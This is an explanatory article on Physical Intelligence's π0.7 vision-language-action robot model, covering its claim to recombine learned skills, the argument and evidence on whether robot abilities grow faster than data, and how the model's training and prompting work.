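# Physical Intelligence's case that recombining skills speeds progress towards general-purpose robots

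## What did Physical Intelligence claim in April 2026?

π0.7 is a neural network that controls robots. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, released it on 16 April 2026 together with a technical paper, Ai, Amin and colleagues' *π0.7* (2026), and a shorter post on the company's website, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). The company claimed that the model can combine skills it learned in separate tasks, and can therefore do things for which nobody collected training data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, or folding shirts with a type of robot that had never folded laundry in training. It also claimed that this single model, with no extra training for any one task, works about as well as the models it had earlier built for one task each.

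Sergey Levine, a co-founder, has concluded from the first claim that once a model recombines skills, its abilities should grow more than linearly with its data. The first claim is itself a large one in robotics because of how robots learn, though it may sound modest to anyone used to chatbots, which routinely handle unfamiliar requests.

### How robots learn a task

Most factory robots do not learn. Engineers program an arm to make the same weld in the same spot, and even that takes a lot of work. This approach fails in a home. A fixed sequence of motions may be enough for a t-shirt lying flat, but a heap of laundry can be crumpled in any number of ways, as Physical Intelligence observed in the post on its first model, *π0* (2024).

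Researchers therefore have robots imitate people. A person repeats a task many times by steering the robot with hand controls (teleoperation), while a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements. Researchers then train a neural network on the recordings until it can roughly reproduce the person's movements from the images and the arms' positions. Collecting the recordings is slow. For one model, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and over 17 months its workers steered them through more than 130,000 small jobs, such as picking up objects and opening drawers, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026).

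The makers of language models never faced this problem because they could take text that people had already put on the web. Hardly anyone had been uploading the joint angles of robot arms. As a result, Physical Intelligence said when it released its first model, teaching a robot a new skill required people to collect large amounts of data with that particular robot and for that particular use. Knowing how to fold towels did not help a robot make coffee, so somebody still had to teleoperate it through that task.

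In imitation learning, small errors also compound, and spending more time does not fix this. If the gripper lands a centimetre off, the scene differs a little from anything in the recordings, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong, and by more. In its later post *π*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence attributed the unreliability of robots that learn only from demonstrations to these compounding errors. According to the company, it is not hard to get such a robot to succeed half the time, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time. A chatbot that gives one finished answer has much less of this problem, because its surroundings don't change between one word and the next.

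### Vision-language-action models

π0.7 belongs to a class of neural networks that researchers call vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out robot movements. To build one, researchers start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from text and pictures on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots.

Google gave this class of models its name in July 2023 with RT-2. According to Lee, the researchers sent the model an image from the robot's camera and a question about what the robot should do next. The model output a short string of whole numbers, which the robot's software translated into a target position and angle for the gripper and how far to open it. After the arm moved a few inches, the researchers' system sent the same question with a new image. This cycle sometimes repeated dozens of times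 for one instruction.

In a well-known trial, the team set a can of Coca-Cola beside photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although none of the robot recordings involved her; the model had learned her face from web data. This was a kind of generalization, but the new element was a name, and the robots had already practised tasks like moving a small object across a counter. Ai and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe the field before π0.7. Earlier models, they write, could reach for an object whose name was new to them but could not perform new tasks.

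π0.7 works on the same principle with finer control. It has about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Some 4 billion of them come from Gemma3, a vision-language model that Google had made freely available, and 860 million form an "action expert", a smaller network that generates the movements. The input consists of up to four camera views, each with up to six frames from the past few seconds, plus the current position of the robot's joints and a prompt. The output is a batch of 50 movement commands. On most of the company's robots that is one second of motion, and the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a newly computed batch.

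The model assigns a probability π(*a* | *o*, *C*) to a stretch of recorded actions *a*, given the recent observations *o* and the context *C*, which is everything in the prompt. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *C*) over the recordings, though strictly the action expert's training raises an approximate lower bound on that quantity. In an ordinary VLA, *C* is a brief instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". In π0.7 it contains much more, and the company credits the new abilities to that change together with more varied data.

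Physical Intelligence calls π0.7 a robot foundation model, meaning one large model, trained on many tasks and many robots, that serves as a common base for all of them. Until recently, such a base was seldom good enough to use without further training. According to Ai and colleagues, earlier VLAs often struggled even with instructions they had trained on. Engineers therefore fine-tuned the general model on data for one task, turning it into a specialist. Specialists can be very good. In the company's demonstrations from November 2025, one made espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, and another assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. But each new job requires another round of data and training, and leaves the company with another model to maintain. The second of the April claims was that a single model now matches the specialists, which would remove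 the need to fine-tune a separate model for each task.

### Skills, tasks and new combinations

The first claim depends on a distinction between skills and tasks. A skill is a reusable piece of behaviour, such as grasping a handle or pouring. A task is a job somebody might ask for, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and usually requires several skills. The boundary is loose, since picking up a spoon can count as either, but many tasks rely on a smaller set of shared skills.

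Compositional generalization means doing a new task by combining skills or concepts that the model learned separately. A strict test would use a held-out combination, a task whose parts all occur in the training data but never together. For example, a robot passes if it loads a vegetable into an air fryer's drawer on request after training on some recordings of robots opening drawers and others of robots putting vegetables into bowls. If the recordings already include a robot loading an air fryer, success may only reflect memorization.

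Physical Intelligence explained the idea by comparing it to language models. A model that can translate English into French and write JSON, a strict format of labels and values that computer programs use to exchange data, can deliver a French translation in JSON even if nobody trained it on translations in that format. The company said that robot models understood many concepts but had not combined skills in new ways like this, for instance to use an unfamiliar tool or kitchen appliance.

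The comparison explains the term well but makes the robot's problem look easier than it is. Translating text into French hardly interferes with formatting it as JSON. Physical skills happen in sequence, and each has to start from wherever the last one left things. If the robot opens a drawer only halfway, that spoils the next step, even if the robot is generally good at placing vegetables. Composition in robotics is therefore subject to the compounding errors described above, which is one reason to measure it on real robots rather than infer it from how language models perform.

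Physical Intelligence also presented a second ability, alongside the work with kitchen appliances, as a sign of recombination. In cross-embodiment transfer, a skill recorded on one type of robot works on another. People had taught laundry folding mostly on a light pair of arms, and π0.7 then folded shirts with two UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier industrial machines. This is recombination in a sense, since the task and the robot had each appeared in training but never together. Ai and colleagues test the two abilities separately, and it is better to keep them apart, because folding shirts with the UR5e arms only moves a familiar task to a different robot. Loading an air fryer is a new task, so it bears most directly on the claim about recombining skills.

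### From π0 to π0.7

The company's first model, π0, appeared in October 2024. It combined a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with a new way of generating smooth movements, at up to 50 commands a second, and it learned from the company's own recordings on eight kinds of robot and from public data. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and controlled robots in homes that were not in the training data, where they put away dishes and made beds. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, called it the first demonstration of its kind for a system that learns the whole job from data. The company wrote in the accompanying post, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), that new skills were not the model's aim. In November 2025 the company introduced π0.6, which had a somewhat larger base and could handle more varied prompts, along with specialist models named π*0.6. The specialists practised their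 tasks on real robots and learned from the results, a method known as reinforcement learning. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. π0.7 adds a memory of recent camera images and a much richer prompt, and it trains on data that the specialists produced, so that one general model can take over what they had learned.

As of late October 2026, the model was still the newest one the company listed by name. Between 2024 and 2025, the company had already shown that its models could cope with new rooms and could become reliable at a single task with enough practice, but neither result required a robot to do a task that nobody had taught it.

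### The company and its researchers

Physical Intelligence describes its goal as a model that "will control any robot to do any task". According to AI Engineer's *Physical Intelligence*, a short company profile, seven people founded the company in 2024: Karol Hausman (the chief executive), Levine, Brian Ichter, Chelsea Finn, Adnan Esmail, Quan Vuong and Lachy Groom. Five roboticists left Google to help found it. Hausman had been on the RT-2 team there. In a March 2026 interview, he recalled that the Taylor Swift trial was when it "clicked" that knowledge from the internet could steer a robot's motions. Levine is also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley.

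Two other researchers have also said the results surprised them. Lucy Shi was first author on *Hi Robot*, a 2025 paper on getting robots to follow open-ended instructions, and language is central to how people direct π0.7 through unfamiliar tasks. Ashwin Balakrishna had worked on two earlier VLAs, the open-source OpenVLA and Google's Gemini Robotics, so he had seen first-hand what such models usually fail to do. Both co-wrote the π0.7 paper, as did Levine and Hausman. Their surprise is informed by experience, but they also built the model and ran the tests.

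### How strongly the company put it

Ai and colleagues state their claim more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. Their title refers to "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear without anyone having trained the model for them. They use "emergent" in this sense when they ask whether skills carry over to robots for which nobody collected data on the task. In the introduction, they write that the model shows "strong signs of compositional generalization". The abstract contains neither phrase and mostly lists what the robots did. In the closing discussion, they drop "strong signs of" and write that the model "exhibits" compositional generalization.

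Physical Intelligence opens its post by announcing a "step-change in generalization", but writes only of "first signs", "initial signs" and "early signs" when it discusses recombining skills. The two are compatible, because the step-change covers all the results together, including new instructions, new robots and parity with the specialists, while the hedges apply to recombination in particular. Someone who reads only the first sentence will come away with a stronger claim than the company made.

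The company had good reason to hedge. When the researchers gave the robot only the instruction to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it completed just part of the task, after some false starts. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step commands. Ai and colleagues report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data and lie between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. The rates on unseen tasks are high by the field's standards, but a household robot that fails one time in four would still need someone to supervise it.

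The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* also described the results as early signs and questioned whether the air fryer task was as new to the model as the company suggested.

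## Why would recombining skills make abilities grow faster than data?

If every new task needs its own recordings, ten times as much data yields ten times as many tasks. But Levine told TechCrunch that once a model goes beyond the tasks its makers collected data for and starts to recombine what it has learned, its capabilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data" (quoted in Machine Herald's 2026 report on π0.7).

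Levine did not spell out the reasoning there, but it seems to need three premises:

1. Tasks share skills.
2. A model can separate a skill from the tasks in which it saw that skill.
3. A model can join skills on request, in combinations that nobody has shown it.

A model crosses the threshold when it can combine skills on request. Tasks already share skills, and a model can gradually get better at separating them. But until it can also combine them, a new recording of somebody opening a drawer helps only with the task in the recording. Once it can, the same recording helps a little with every task that involves a drawer.

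Levine had described a related threshold in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. While working on π0.5, he said, the researchers noticed that once the model was good enough, they could improve it further just by telling it what to do next, without steering its arms. This is a separate reason to expect faster progress, because teaching takes less effort, but it does not by itself make the number of tasks grow faster than the data.

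"Capabilities" here could mean the number of tasks a model can do, its success rate on a fixed task, or its prediction error, which is how far its output lies from what the person in the recording did. Success rate may climb steeply for a while but cannot exceed 100%, and in other fields prediction error falls more and more slowly as data accumulates. Only the number of tasks has an obvious reason to grow faster than linearly, because the number of possible combinations of skills grows faster than the number of skills.

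### The arithmetic of combinations

This illustration does not come from Levine or his company. Suppose a robot has to pick up one of *K* objects, put it in one of *K* containers and press one of *K* buttons. There are *K*³ such tasks. The number a person has to demonstrate depends on what the demonstrations must cover before the model can do the rest.

| What the model must see once | Tasks to demonstrate | With *K* = 4 | With *K* = 10 | Tasks covered grow as |
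|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | *K*³ | 64 of 64 | 1,000 of 1,000 | data |
| Every pair of options | *K*² | 16 of 64 | 100 of 1,000 | data to the power 1.5 |
| Every single option | *K* | 4 of 64 | 10 of 1,000 | data to the power 3 |

In the middle row, *K*² demonstrated tasks are enough to cover every pair, because each task contains three pairs (object with container, object with button, container with button) and the tasks can be chosen so that no pair repeats. If *D* is the number of demonstrated tasks, then *D* = *K*² and the robot can do *K*³ = *D*^1.5 tasks. Each added demonstration also yields more new tasks as the number of options grows. Going from four options of each kind to five takes 9 more demonstrated tasks and adds 61 tasks the robot can do, about 7 for each demonstrated task. Going from ten to eleven takes 21 and adds 331, or about 16 for each.

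All of this growth comes from adding objects, containers and buttons. Once the model has mastered the 64 tasks, a thousand more recordings of the same four objects add nothing. The result also no longer holds if a model must see a fixed share of all combinations. Even if that share is as low as 5%, the number of tasks grows only in proportion to the data, though such a model would still save its makers a great deal of work.

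Longer tasks could raise or lower the exponent. If tasks have *n* factors instead of three, and the training data must include every combination of *t* options, the exponent is at most *n*/*t*. It rises with task length if pairs are still enough, but falls to 1 if the data must include every complete task.

### A robot experiment with 64 tasks

In July 2026, a Berkeley group that does not include Levine tested almost exactly this case in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A simulated arm had to pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four coloured buttons to light a matching lamp, which gives 64 possible tasks. The researchers trained a fairly small neural network on demonstrations of some of these tasks, generated by a motion-planning program, and tested it on the others. They ran 30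 trials per task and repeated the training three times.

They began with a theorem about what can go wrong on held-out combinations. Let Δ be the gap between the model's average error in the tests and in training. Then

|Δ| ≤ *M* × ( ‖*q*(*l*ᵢ) − *p*(*l*ᵢ)‖₁ + E‖*q*(*l*₋ᵢ | *l*ᵢ) − *p*(*l*₋ᵢ | *l*ᵢ)‖₁ + E‖*q*(*z*, *a* | *l*) − *p*(*z*, *a* | *l*)‖₁ )

*p* is the distribution of the training data and *q* is the distribution of the test data. The full instruction is *l*, one part of it (say, the object) is *l*ᵢ, and *l*₋ᵢ is the rest. The robot's observations are *z* and its actions *a*, *M* is the largest possible error, and E stands for an average over the training data. The double bars add up the differences between two distributions, giving 0 if they match and 2 if they do not overlap. From left to right, the gap can come from parts that were missing or rare in training, from familiar parts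 in new combinations, and from scenes and movements that differ even under the same instruction.

The bound is useful for sorting causes but too loose to predict much. If the tests cover all 64 tasks evenly and every option appears equally often in training, the term for new combinations of familiar parts equals 1.875 with 4 training tasks, 1.75 with 8 and 1.5 with 16. The robot's results changed far more than this term did.

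| Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Success on held-out tasks | Equivalent in whole tasks | Prediction error on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 0.83% | about 0.5 | 0.0342 |
| 8 | 56 | 23.93% | about 13 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 48 | 82.29% | about 40 | 0.0076 |

The fourth column multiplies the success rate by the number of held-out tasks, so "about 13" means the equivalent of 13 fully successful tasks, with the successes spread over 56. Every training set contained each object, container and button at least once, so the failure with four training tasks cannot be due to the robot never having seen one of them. The failure also rules out the most optimistic row of the illustration, in which seeing each option once is enough.

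Doubling the training tasks from 8 to 16 tripled the number of untrained tasks the robot could do, which at first sight fits Levine's prediction. But the gain per added training task was nearly constant, at about 3.2 untrained tasks between 4 and 8 training tasks and about 3.3 between 8 and 16. On these three points, growth after the threshold is linear, and it is more than proportional because the robot gained almost nothing before the threshold.

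The experiment also had little room to show acceleration. With 16 training tasks, only 48 others remained, and the robot's results on those were already equivalent to completing 40 of them. Results levelled off at about that point, and training on all 64 tasks gave an overall success rate of 78.6%. To see acceleration, Wang and colleagues would have had to add more options, but they kept to four of each kind. Their closest test was a simpler version without the button, which had 16 tasks and in which results levelled off at about 8 training tasks. Adding the button quadrupled the number of tasks but only doubled the number the robot had to train on. That is better than linear, but it rests on one comparison between two rough figures.

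The experiment also differs from Levine's claim in that Wang and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrations the same and varied only how many tasks they covered. In one respect the result is more impressive than what Levine said, since the robot gained dozens of tasks without extra data. But the experiment measures how abilities grow with the number of different tasks in training, and doesn't show what happens when a company simply collects more data.

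Pairs mattered much as they did in the illustration. The robot generally did better on held-out tasks whose pairs it had already seen, especially when the training set was small. The researchers then picked 16 tasks that together contain every pair exactly once. Training on these gave 78.2% on the other 48, almost the same as the 78.6% from training on the full set. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on the full set, because each task got four times as many demonstrations.

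In another test, the researchers trained the network on just four tasks, in which object 1 always went with container 1 and button 1, object 2 with container 2 and button 2, and so on. It did well on those four, but its success rate on the rest was 0.4%. After a short round of further training on a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate on the rest rose to 54.7%. A network that learned from the same total amount of data without the earlier training did much worse. The 54.7% doesn't measure recombination, because the network had by then seen a demonstration of every task. But one demonstration is very little from which to learn grasping and placing, so the network most likely already had the skills and could not select the right ones when given an unfamiliar instruction. That fits the idea that the threshold lies in joining skills on request.

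Results were worse when the steps depended on each other. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named the container only for the second object, so the robot had to take account of the later step to place the first object correctly. In one configuration, it succeeded 62% of the time on training tasks and 16% on held-out ones. Seeing more pairings of the first object with the second container helped. A network given only the current step of the instruction did well on the independent pick-place-press tasks but could not solve this one reliably, because it never received the later step. Household work has many such dependencies. For example, where somebody puts the frying basket down affects whether there is room for the plate.

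It is uncertain how far any of this applies to π0.7. The Berkeley network learned robot control from scratch on top of a ready-made image encoder, and Wang and colleagues list large pretrained VLAs as future work. In their only trial with human demonstrations, the robot trained on 9 of 27 tasks, then succeeded 12% of the time on those and 13% on the other 18. These rates are nearly equal, but success on the training tasks was too low for the comparison to provide much evidence about recombination.

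Pairs may not always be enough, either. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) used 256 simulated tasks that combine four factors with four options each. It trained a model on varying numbers of these tasks to generate practice data for 32 unseen ones. The model still did well with 98 training tasks, but its results declined with fewer and fell steeply near 56. A random choice of 56 tasks would include about 98% of all pairs, so this model probably needed to see larger groups of options together. If it needed every group of three, the exponent in the earlier arithmetic would drop to 4/3 at best.

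### What language models add to the case

Researchers have measured growth with data far more thoroughly in language models than in robots, and prediction error there shows diminishing returns. For Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study this, the error is approximately

*L* = 1.61 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of word fragments in the training text. The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. With 100 billion fragments the data term is about 0.34. Ten times as much text brings it down to 0.18, and ten times as much again to 0.09. Each step costs ten times more than the last and removes about half as much error.

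Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, showed how such a curve can coexist with rapid growth in combinations, even though it seems to count against Levine's argument. They assume that understanding any piece of text takes a handful of skills, drawn at random from a large stock. If pieces are joined in twos, a model that makes mistakes on a small share of single pieces makes them on at most twice that share of the two-piece texts. So if its error rate halves, it does as well on two-piece texts as it used to do on single pieces. Each two-piece text draws on twice as many skills, so the same mathematics that gave the model's competence on single skills now gives its competence on pairs of skills.

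Making the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable error. In this theory, a model that is competent at single skills therefore becomes competent at pairs after one tenfold enlargement, and at groups of four after another. With 1,000 skills, there are 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four. No training text could contain them all, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them must have learned to combine the skills in most of those groups without having seen them together in training.

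The assumption that skills are drawn at random fits robotics poorly. Writers mix topics and turns of phrase freely, but robot recordings tend to show the same skills together, because people fold laundry on tables and open air fryers in kitchens. Arora and Goyal also measure competence on text of the same general kind as the training text, and say that their definition does not cover a change in that distribution. An unfamiliar kitchen appliance may well be such a change. Their theory therefore shows that diminishing returns in error do not rule out Levine's argument, but it gives little reason to think that robots satisfy its assumptions.

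### The dispute over sudden abilities

Levine's threshold also recalls a debate about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so researchers cannot predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Multi-step arithmetic was a standard example.

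In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities seem to emerge suddenly largely because of how they are scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and an answer earns credit only if all *L* digits are right. The score is then roughly *p* to the power *L*. For a five-digit answer, a steady rise in *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the score sharply, from 8% to 33% to 77%. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's answers by how many digits were wrong, the jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

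The same arithmetic applies to a robot doing a ten-step job. If it completes each step 80% of the time, it finishes the job 11% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 35% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 60%. The Berkeley results show a similar pattern. Each time Wang and colleagues doubled the number of training tasks, the prediction error on held-out tasks fell steadily, by roughly half, while success rose from 1% to 24% to 82%. So a threshold like Levine's could appear even if nothing abrupt happens inside the model.

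Other researchers think that some of the jumps are real. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected to some of the smoother scores. A model can assign more probability to the right answer without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones, so a smooth rise in that probability does not show that the ability was growing all along. They found that certain abilities appear when training error falls below a threshold, and reported that the threshold remains under continuous scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested.

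Levine's claim about how fast the number of tasks grows does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. All-or-nothing scoring is a sensible way to count tasks, since a person who wants a cooked potato gains nothing from a robot that does eight of the ten steps. But if the threshold comes from multiplying many step-by-step probabilities, engineers should be able to predict it by measuring success on single steps. A sharp rise in finished tasks would then also be weak evidence that a model has begun to recombine skills, because better execution of each step would produce the same rise.

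### More data or more varied data?

The comparison with language and vision leaves open the more basic question of whether larger scale brings recombination at all. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report the most encouraging evidence in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They created families of tasks in which each task combined a few modules from a larger stock, then trained ordinary neural networks on part of each family. As they added training tasks and enlarged the networks, performance on the combinations left out of training became nearly perfect. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, as Levine's argument requires.

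This worked only if every module appeared in training and no group of modules appeared only with each other. Performance also dropped noticeably when some modules were rare. If a company recorded all its kitchen work on one robot and all its laundry on another, with nothing to connect the two, its data would break the second condition. Redhardt and colleagues could check these conditions because they had built the tasks themselves. They write that it is still an open question which real-world training sets would be sufficient, because nobody knows the underlying modules.

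*COGITAO* (2025), a study of visual puzzles, found no significant gain in recombination when its researchers enlarged their models from 1 million to 25 million parameters. But they kept the training data the same, and Redhardt and colleagues found that bigger networks help only if there is enough data, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The evidence least favourable to Levine's case comes from a study of images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of a picture, such as colour and shape, and held back some of the combinations. Giving the networks four times as many pictures of the same combinations barely helped. Accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Showing them more combinations did help. Networks trained on under a tenth of the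 combinations did no better than guessing on new ones. Those trained on between a quarter and three quarters reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and those trained on more than three quarters got above 90% on most datasets.

If a robot always had to see three quarters of all combinations, its abilities would grow only in proportion to its data, and Levine's argument would fail. But colour and shape are only two factors, so each pair is a whole task and recombination can save little data. The Berkeley robot needed about half of the 16 tasks in the version without buttons, but only a quarter of the 64 in the version with them. Recombination should help more in jobs with many parts, provided the parts do not depend too closely on each other.

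How a network represents the parts also matters. Uselis and colleagues proved that if it represents each combination as a simple sum of one component for the colour and one for the shape, then two examples per colour and per shape are enough to get all the other combinations right. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100, and the fraction needed shrinks as the number of options grows. Large pretrained vision models partly have this structure. The best exceeded 90% on some properties but did much worse on others. A robot model that starts from a pretrained vision-language model, as π0.7 does, may therefore already separate some properties, at least for what things look like. It is harder to say whether the same is true of movements, since the web contains so few recordings of them.

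Levine emphasizes variety. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), a May interview, he said that for some very repetitive tasks there is "very limited value" to the model in continuing for more than a few hours, while it keeps learning from tasks with endless variation. His "amount of data" is therefore best read as the amount of varied data. If a company doubled its recordings of the same shirt on the same table, its robots would gain hardly any new abilities. Variety is harder to use than it sounds, though, and Ai and colleagues report that simply pooling recordings from many robots, people and earlier models did not give good results.

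## How was π0.7 trained to recombine skills?

Pooling recordings causes problems because people, robots and earlier models do the same job in incompatible ways. Suppose a robot moves a cup past the left side of a bottle in half the recordings and past the right side in the other half. A network that minimizes its average squared error will steer the cup between the two paths and hit the bottle. More generally, Ai and colleagues say that a model trained naively on mixed data averages different ways of working and ends up with a poor one.

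Newer robot models, π0.7 among them, can avoid the collision because they learn a whole range of possible movements and pick one. But they still inherit the mixture. Let *m* stand for the manner of an attempt, such as fast and clean or slow and clumsy. A model that receives only the observations *o* and the instruction *l* learns

π(*a* | *o*, *l*) = Σ *p*(*m* | *o*, *l*) × π(*a* | *o*, *l*, *m*)

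where the sum runs over every manner in the data. The robot then works in each manner about as often as it occurs in the recordings. If seven in ten attempts at folding a shirt were clumsy, roughly seven in ten of the robot's will be too.

Developers usually throw out the poor recordings, which is slow and wastes a lot of data. Physical Intelligence kept them and put *m* into the prompt. The model can then learn each manner separately, and the operator can ask for the fast and clean one.

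### The recordings

The training data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, fixed and mobile, with one or two arms, in laboratories, mock homes and real homes. The researchers added public robot datasets, first-person videos of people doing tasks, and web material such as questions about pictures. They also used recordings of robots controlled by the company's earlier models, including moments when a person stepped in to correct the robot.

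Many of these recordings show demonstrations that failed or succeeded only after a string of mistakes. They are still useful because they show the robot in awkward positions that a careful demonstrator avoids. A robot trained only on clean attempts has no example to follow when its own small errors add up and leave it in one of these positions.

Other recordings show better performance than people usually manage. π0.7 learned by imitating the many attempts that the π*0.6 specialists produced while practising folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. These attempts are labelled for speed and quality, so a prompt that asks for fast, high-quality work can get π0.7 to use what the specialists had learned. Ai and colleagues call this a kind of distillation, the usual term for training one model on the output of another.

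Physical Intelligence excluded from π0.7's training data every recording of a model attempting one of the tasks used to test generalization. Otherwise, π0.7 could have trained on earlier models' attempts at those tasks. The rule covers only what robots did by themselves, so the data may still include people demonstrating something similar.

### The network and what it learns

With its time steps written out, the training objective is to choose the parameters *θ* that maximize

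E [ log π( *a*(*t* : *t*+*H*) | *o*(*t*−*T* : *t*), *C*(*t*) ; *θ* ) ]

Here *t* is a moment in a recording, and E is the average over the training data. The actions *a* are the *H* = 50 commands that followed that moment, the observations *o* cover the preceding *T* seconds, and the prompt *C* can change from one moment to the next. Training should make a clumsy movement likely mainly when the prompt describes a clumsy attempt.

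The Gemma3 backbone processes the images and text. The vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, takes recent frames from each camera, spaced one second apart. It compresses them so that six frames add no more input to the backbone than one. The researchers dropped the older frames from 30% of training examples, so the model can also work without them.

The action expert turns the backbone's results into movements by a method called flow matching. In training, software blends the 50 recorded commands with random noise, and the action expert learns which way to shift each number to get from the noise back to the recording. When the robot runs, the action expert starts from pure noise and makes five such shifts to produce 50 usable commands. Different starting noise can lead to different movements, so the model can sometimes pass the bottle on the left and sometimes on the right, without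 heading for the middle.

The two parts learn from separate signals. The backbone learns to predict a coded version of the movements one symbol at a time, much as a language model predicts words. The action expert can use everything the backbone computes, but its errors do not change the backbone. According to Ai and colleagues, this gives the backbone a steadier training signal.

### What the prompt contains

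The prompt begins with the camera images, followed by any subgoal images and then a line of text. For a robot making tea, the text might be:

> Task: make tea. Subtask: pick up the kettle. Speed: 3000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false. Control Mode: joint.

The subtask instruction is a short command for the next step, and it changes as the job progresses. Annotators produced these commands for training by splitting recordings into segments and describing each one. As a result, a phrase like "open the drawer" can appear in recordings of many different tasks.

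Subgoal images show how the scene should look at the end of the step, from up to three cameras. They supply details that words leave out. For the command "open the fridge door", for example, an image from the wrist camera shows where on the handle the gripper should close. During training, most of these images were later frames of the same recording. A quarter of those frames came from the end of the step and the rest from a random moment within the next four seconds. The researchers also trained the model on artificial images so that it would be used to their flaws.

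Three labels make up the episode metadata:

- Speed is the length of the whole attempt in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, 3000 means one minute.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5, which a person assigns to the attempt.
- The mistake label applies to a single segment. Annotators set it to true where, for example, the robot missed its grasp or did the wrong step.

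If a robot took over two minutes to make tea and knocked over a cup, the recording might be labelled with a speed of 6500 and a quality of 2. Only the part where the robot knocked over the cup would have its mistake label set to true, so the model could still learn from the rest as slow but otherwise normal tea-making.

The control mode specifies whether the output numbers are target angles for the arm's joints (joint mode) or target positions for the gripper (end-effector mode). In end-effector mode, other software converts the target positions into joint angles.

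### Why parts of the prompt are missing in training

The researchers removed parts of the prompt at random during training.

| Part of the prompt | Training examples without it | What the robot gets when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask instruction | 30% of those that have subgoal images | The next command from a person or a high-level policy |
| Subgoal images | 75% | Generated images, or none |
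| Speed, quality and mistake labels | 15% lack all three; each is also dropped separately 5% of the time | A fast attempt's length, 5 and false |
| Control mode | None | Joint or end-effector, depending on the task |

If these omissions are independent, about 73% of examples keep all three metadata labels. Because the model was trained on incomplete prompts, people can, for instance, run the same model with or without subgoal images.

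Only a quarter of the examples include subgoal images, because these images make the problem much easier. Given an image of the scene two seconds from now, the model only has to work out the movement that leads there from the present view. Ai and colleagues found that the model trains significantly faster with such images. If every example had one, the model could presumably do well without learning what the words mean.

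### The world model

During training, the picture of the finished step comes from the recording. A robot at work has no recording of a step it hasn't finished, so a second network, which Physical Intelligence calls a world model, generates the picture. The researchers started from BAGEL, an off-the-shelf model with 14 billion parameters that can interpret, edit and generate images, and trained it further on robot recordings and first-person videos of people. For each example, the world model received three camera views, a subtask instruction and the episode metadata, and had to generate the same three views as they were at the end of the step.

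Image quality depended heavily on the annotations, especially on how accurately annotators had marked the start and end of each step, so the researchers used only the recordings with the best annotations. They mixed in public image-editing and video data so that the network would keep what it had learned from the web.

The world model also lets π0.7 benefit from videos of people. Those videos contain no joint commands that a robot could copy, but they show what an appliance looks like after someone has opened it. The world model can learn this and generate an image of the opened appliance, and π0.7 then only has to find movements that make the scene match that image.

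The world model refines each set of images 25 times, which takes 1.25 seconds on four Nvidia H100 chips. In that time, most of the company's robots carry out about 60 commands, so the world model always works from a slightly outdated view.

### One run, step by step

Suppose somebody asks the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer.

1. The operator enters the task and chooses the control mode. The quality label is always 5 and the mistake label always false. For speed, engineers use the 15th percentile of the recorded lengths for that task, so the prompt asks for an attempt faster than about 85% of those in the data. A task that nobody has recorded has no such percentile, so somebody must choose a number.
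2. A person or a high-level policy gives the first subtask instruction, "open the air fryer".
3. The world model draws the open air fryer as the front and wrist cameras would see it.
4. π0.7 computes 50 commands. This takes 38 milliseconds in the simplest configuration and up to 127 with memory and subgoal images. The robot carries out only the start of the batch, 0.3 or 0.5 seconds' worth on most of the robots.
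5. The arms keep moving while π0.7 computes the next batch. To prepare the model for this, the researchers simulated delays of up to 12 commands in training, so it learned to continue smoothly from movements already under way.
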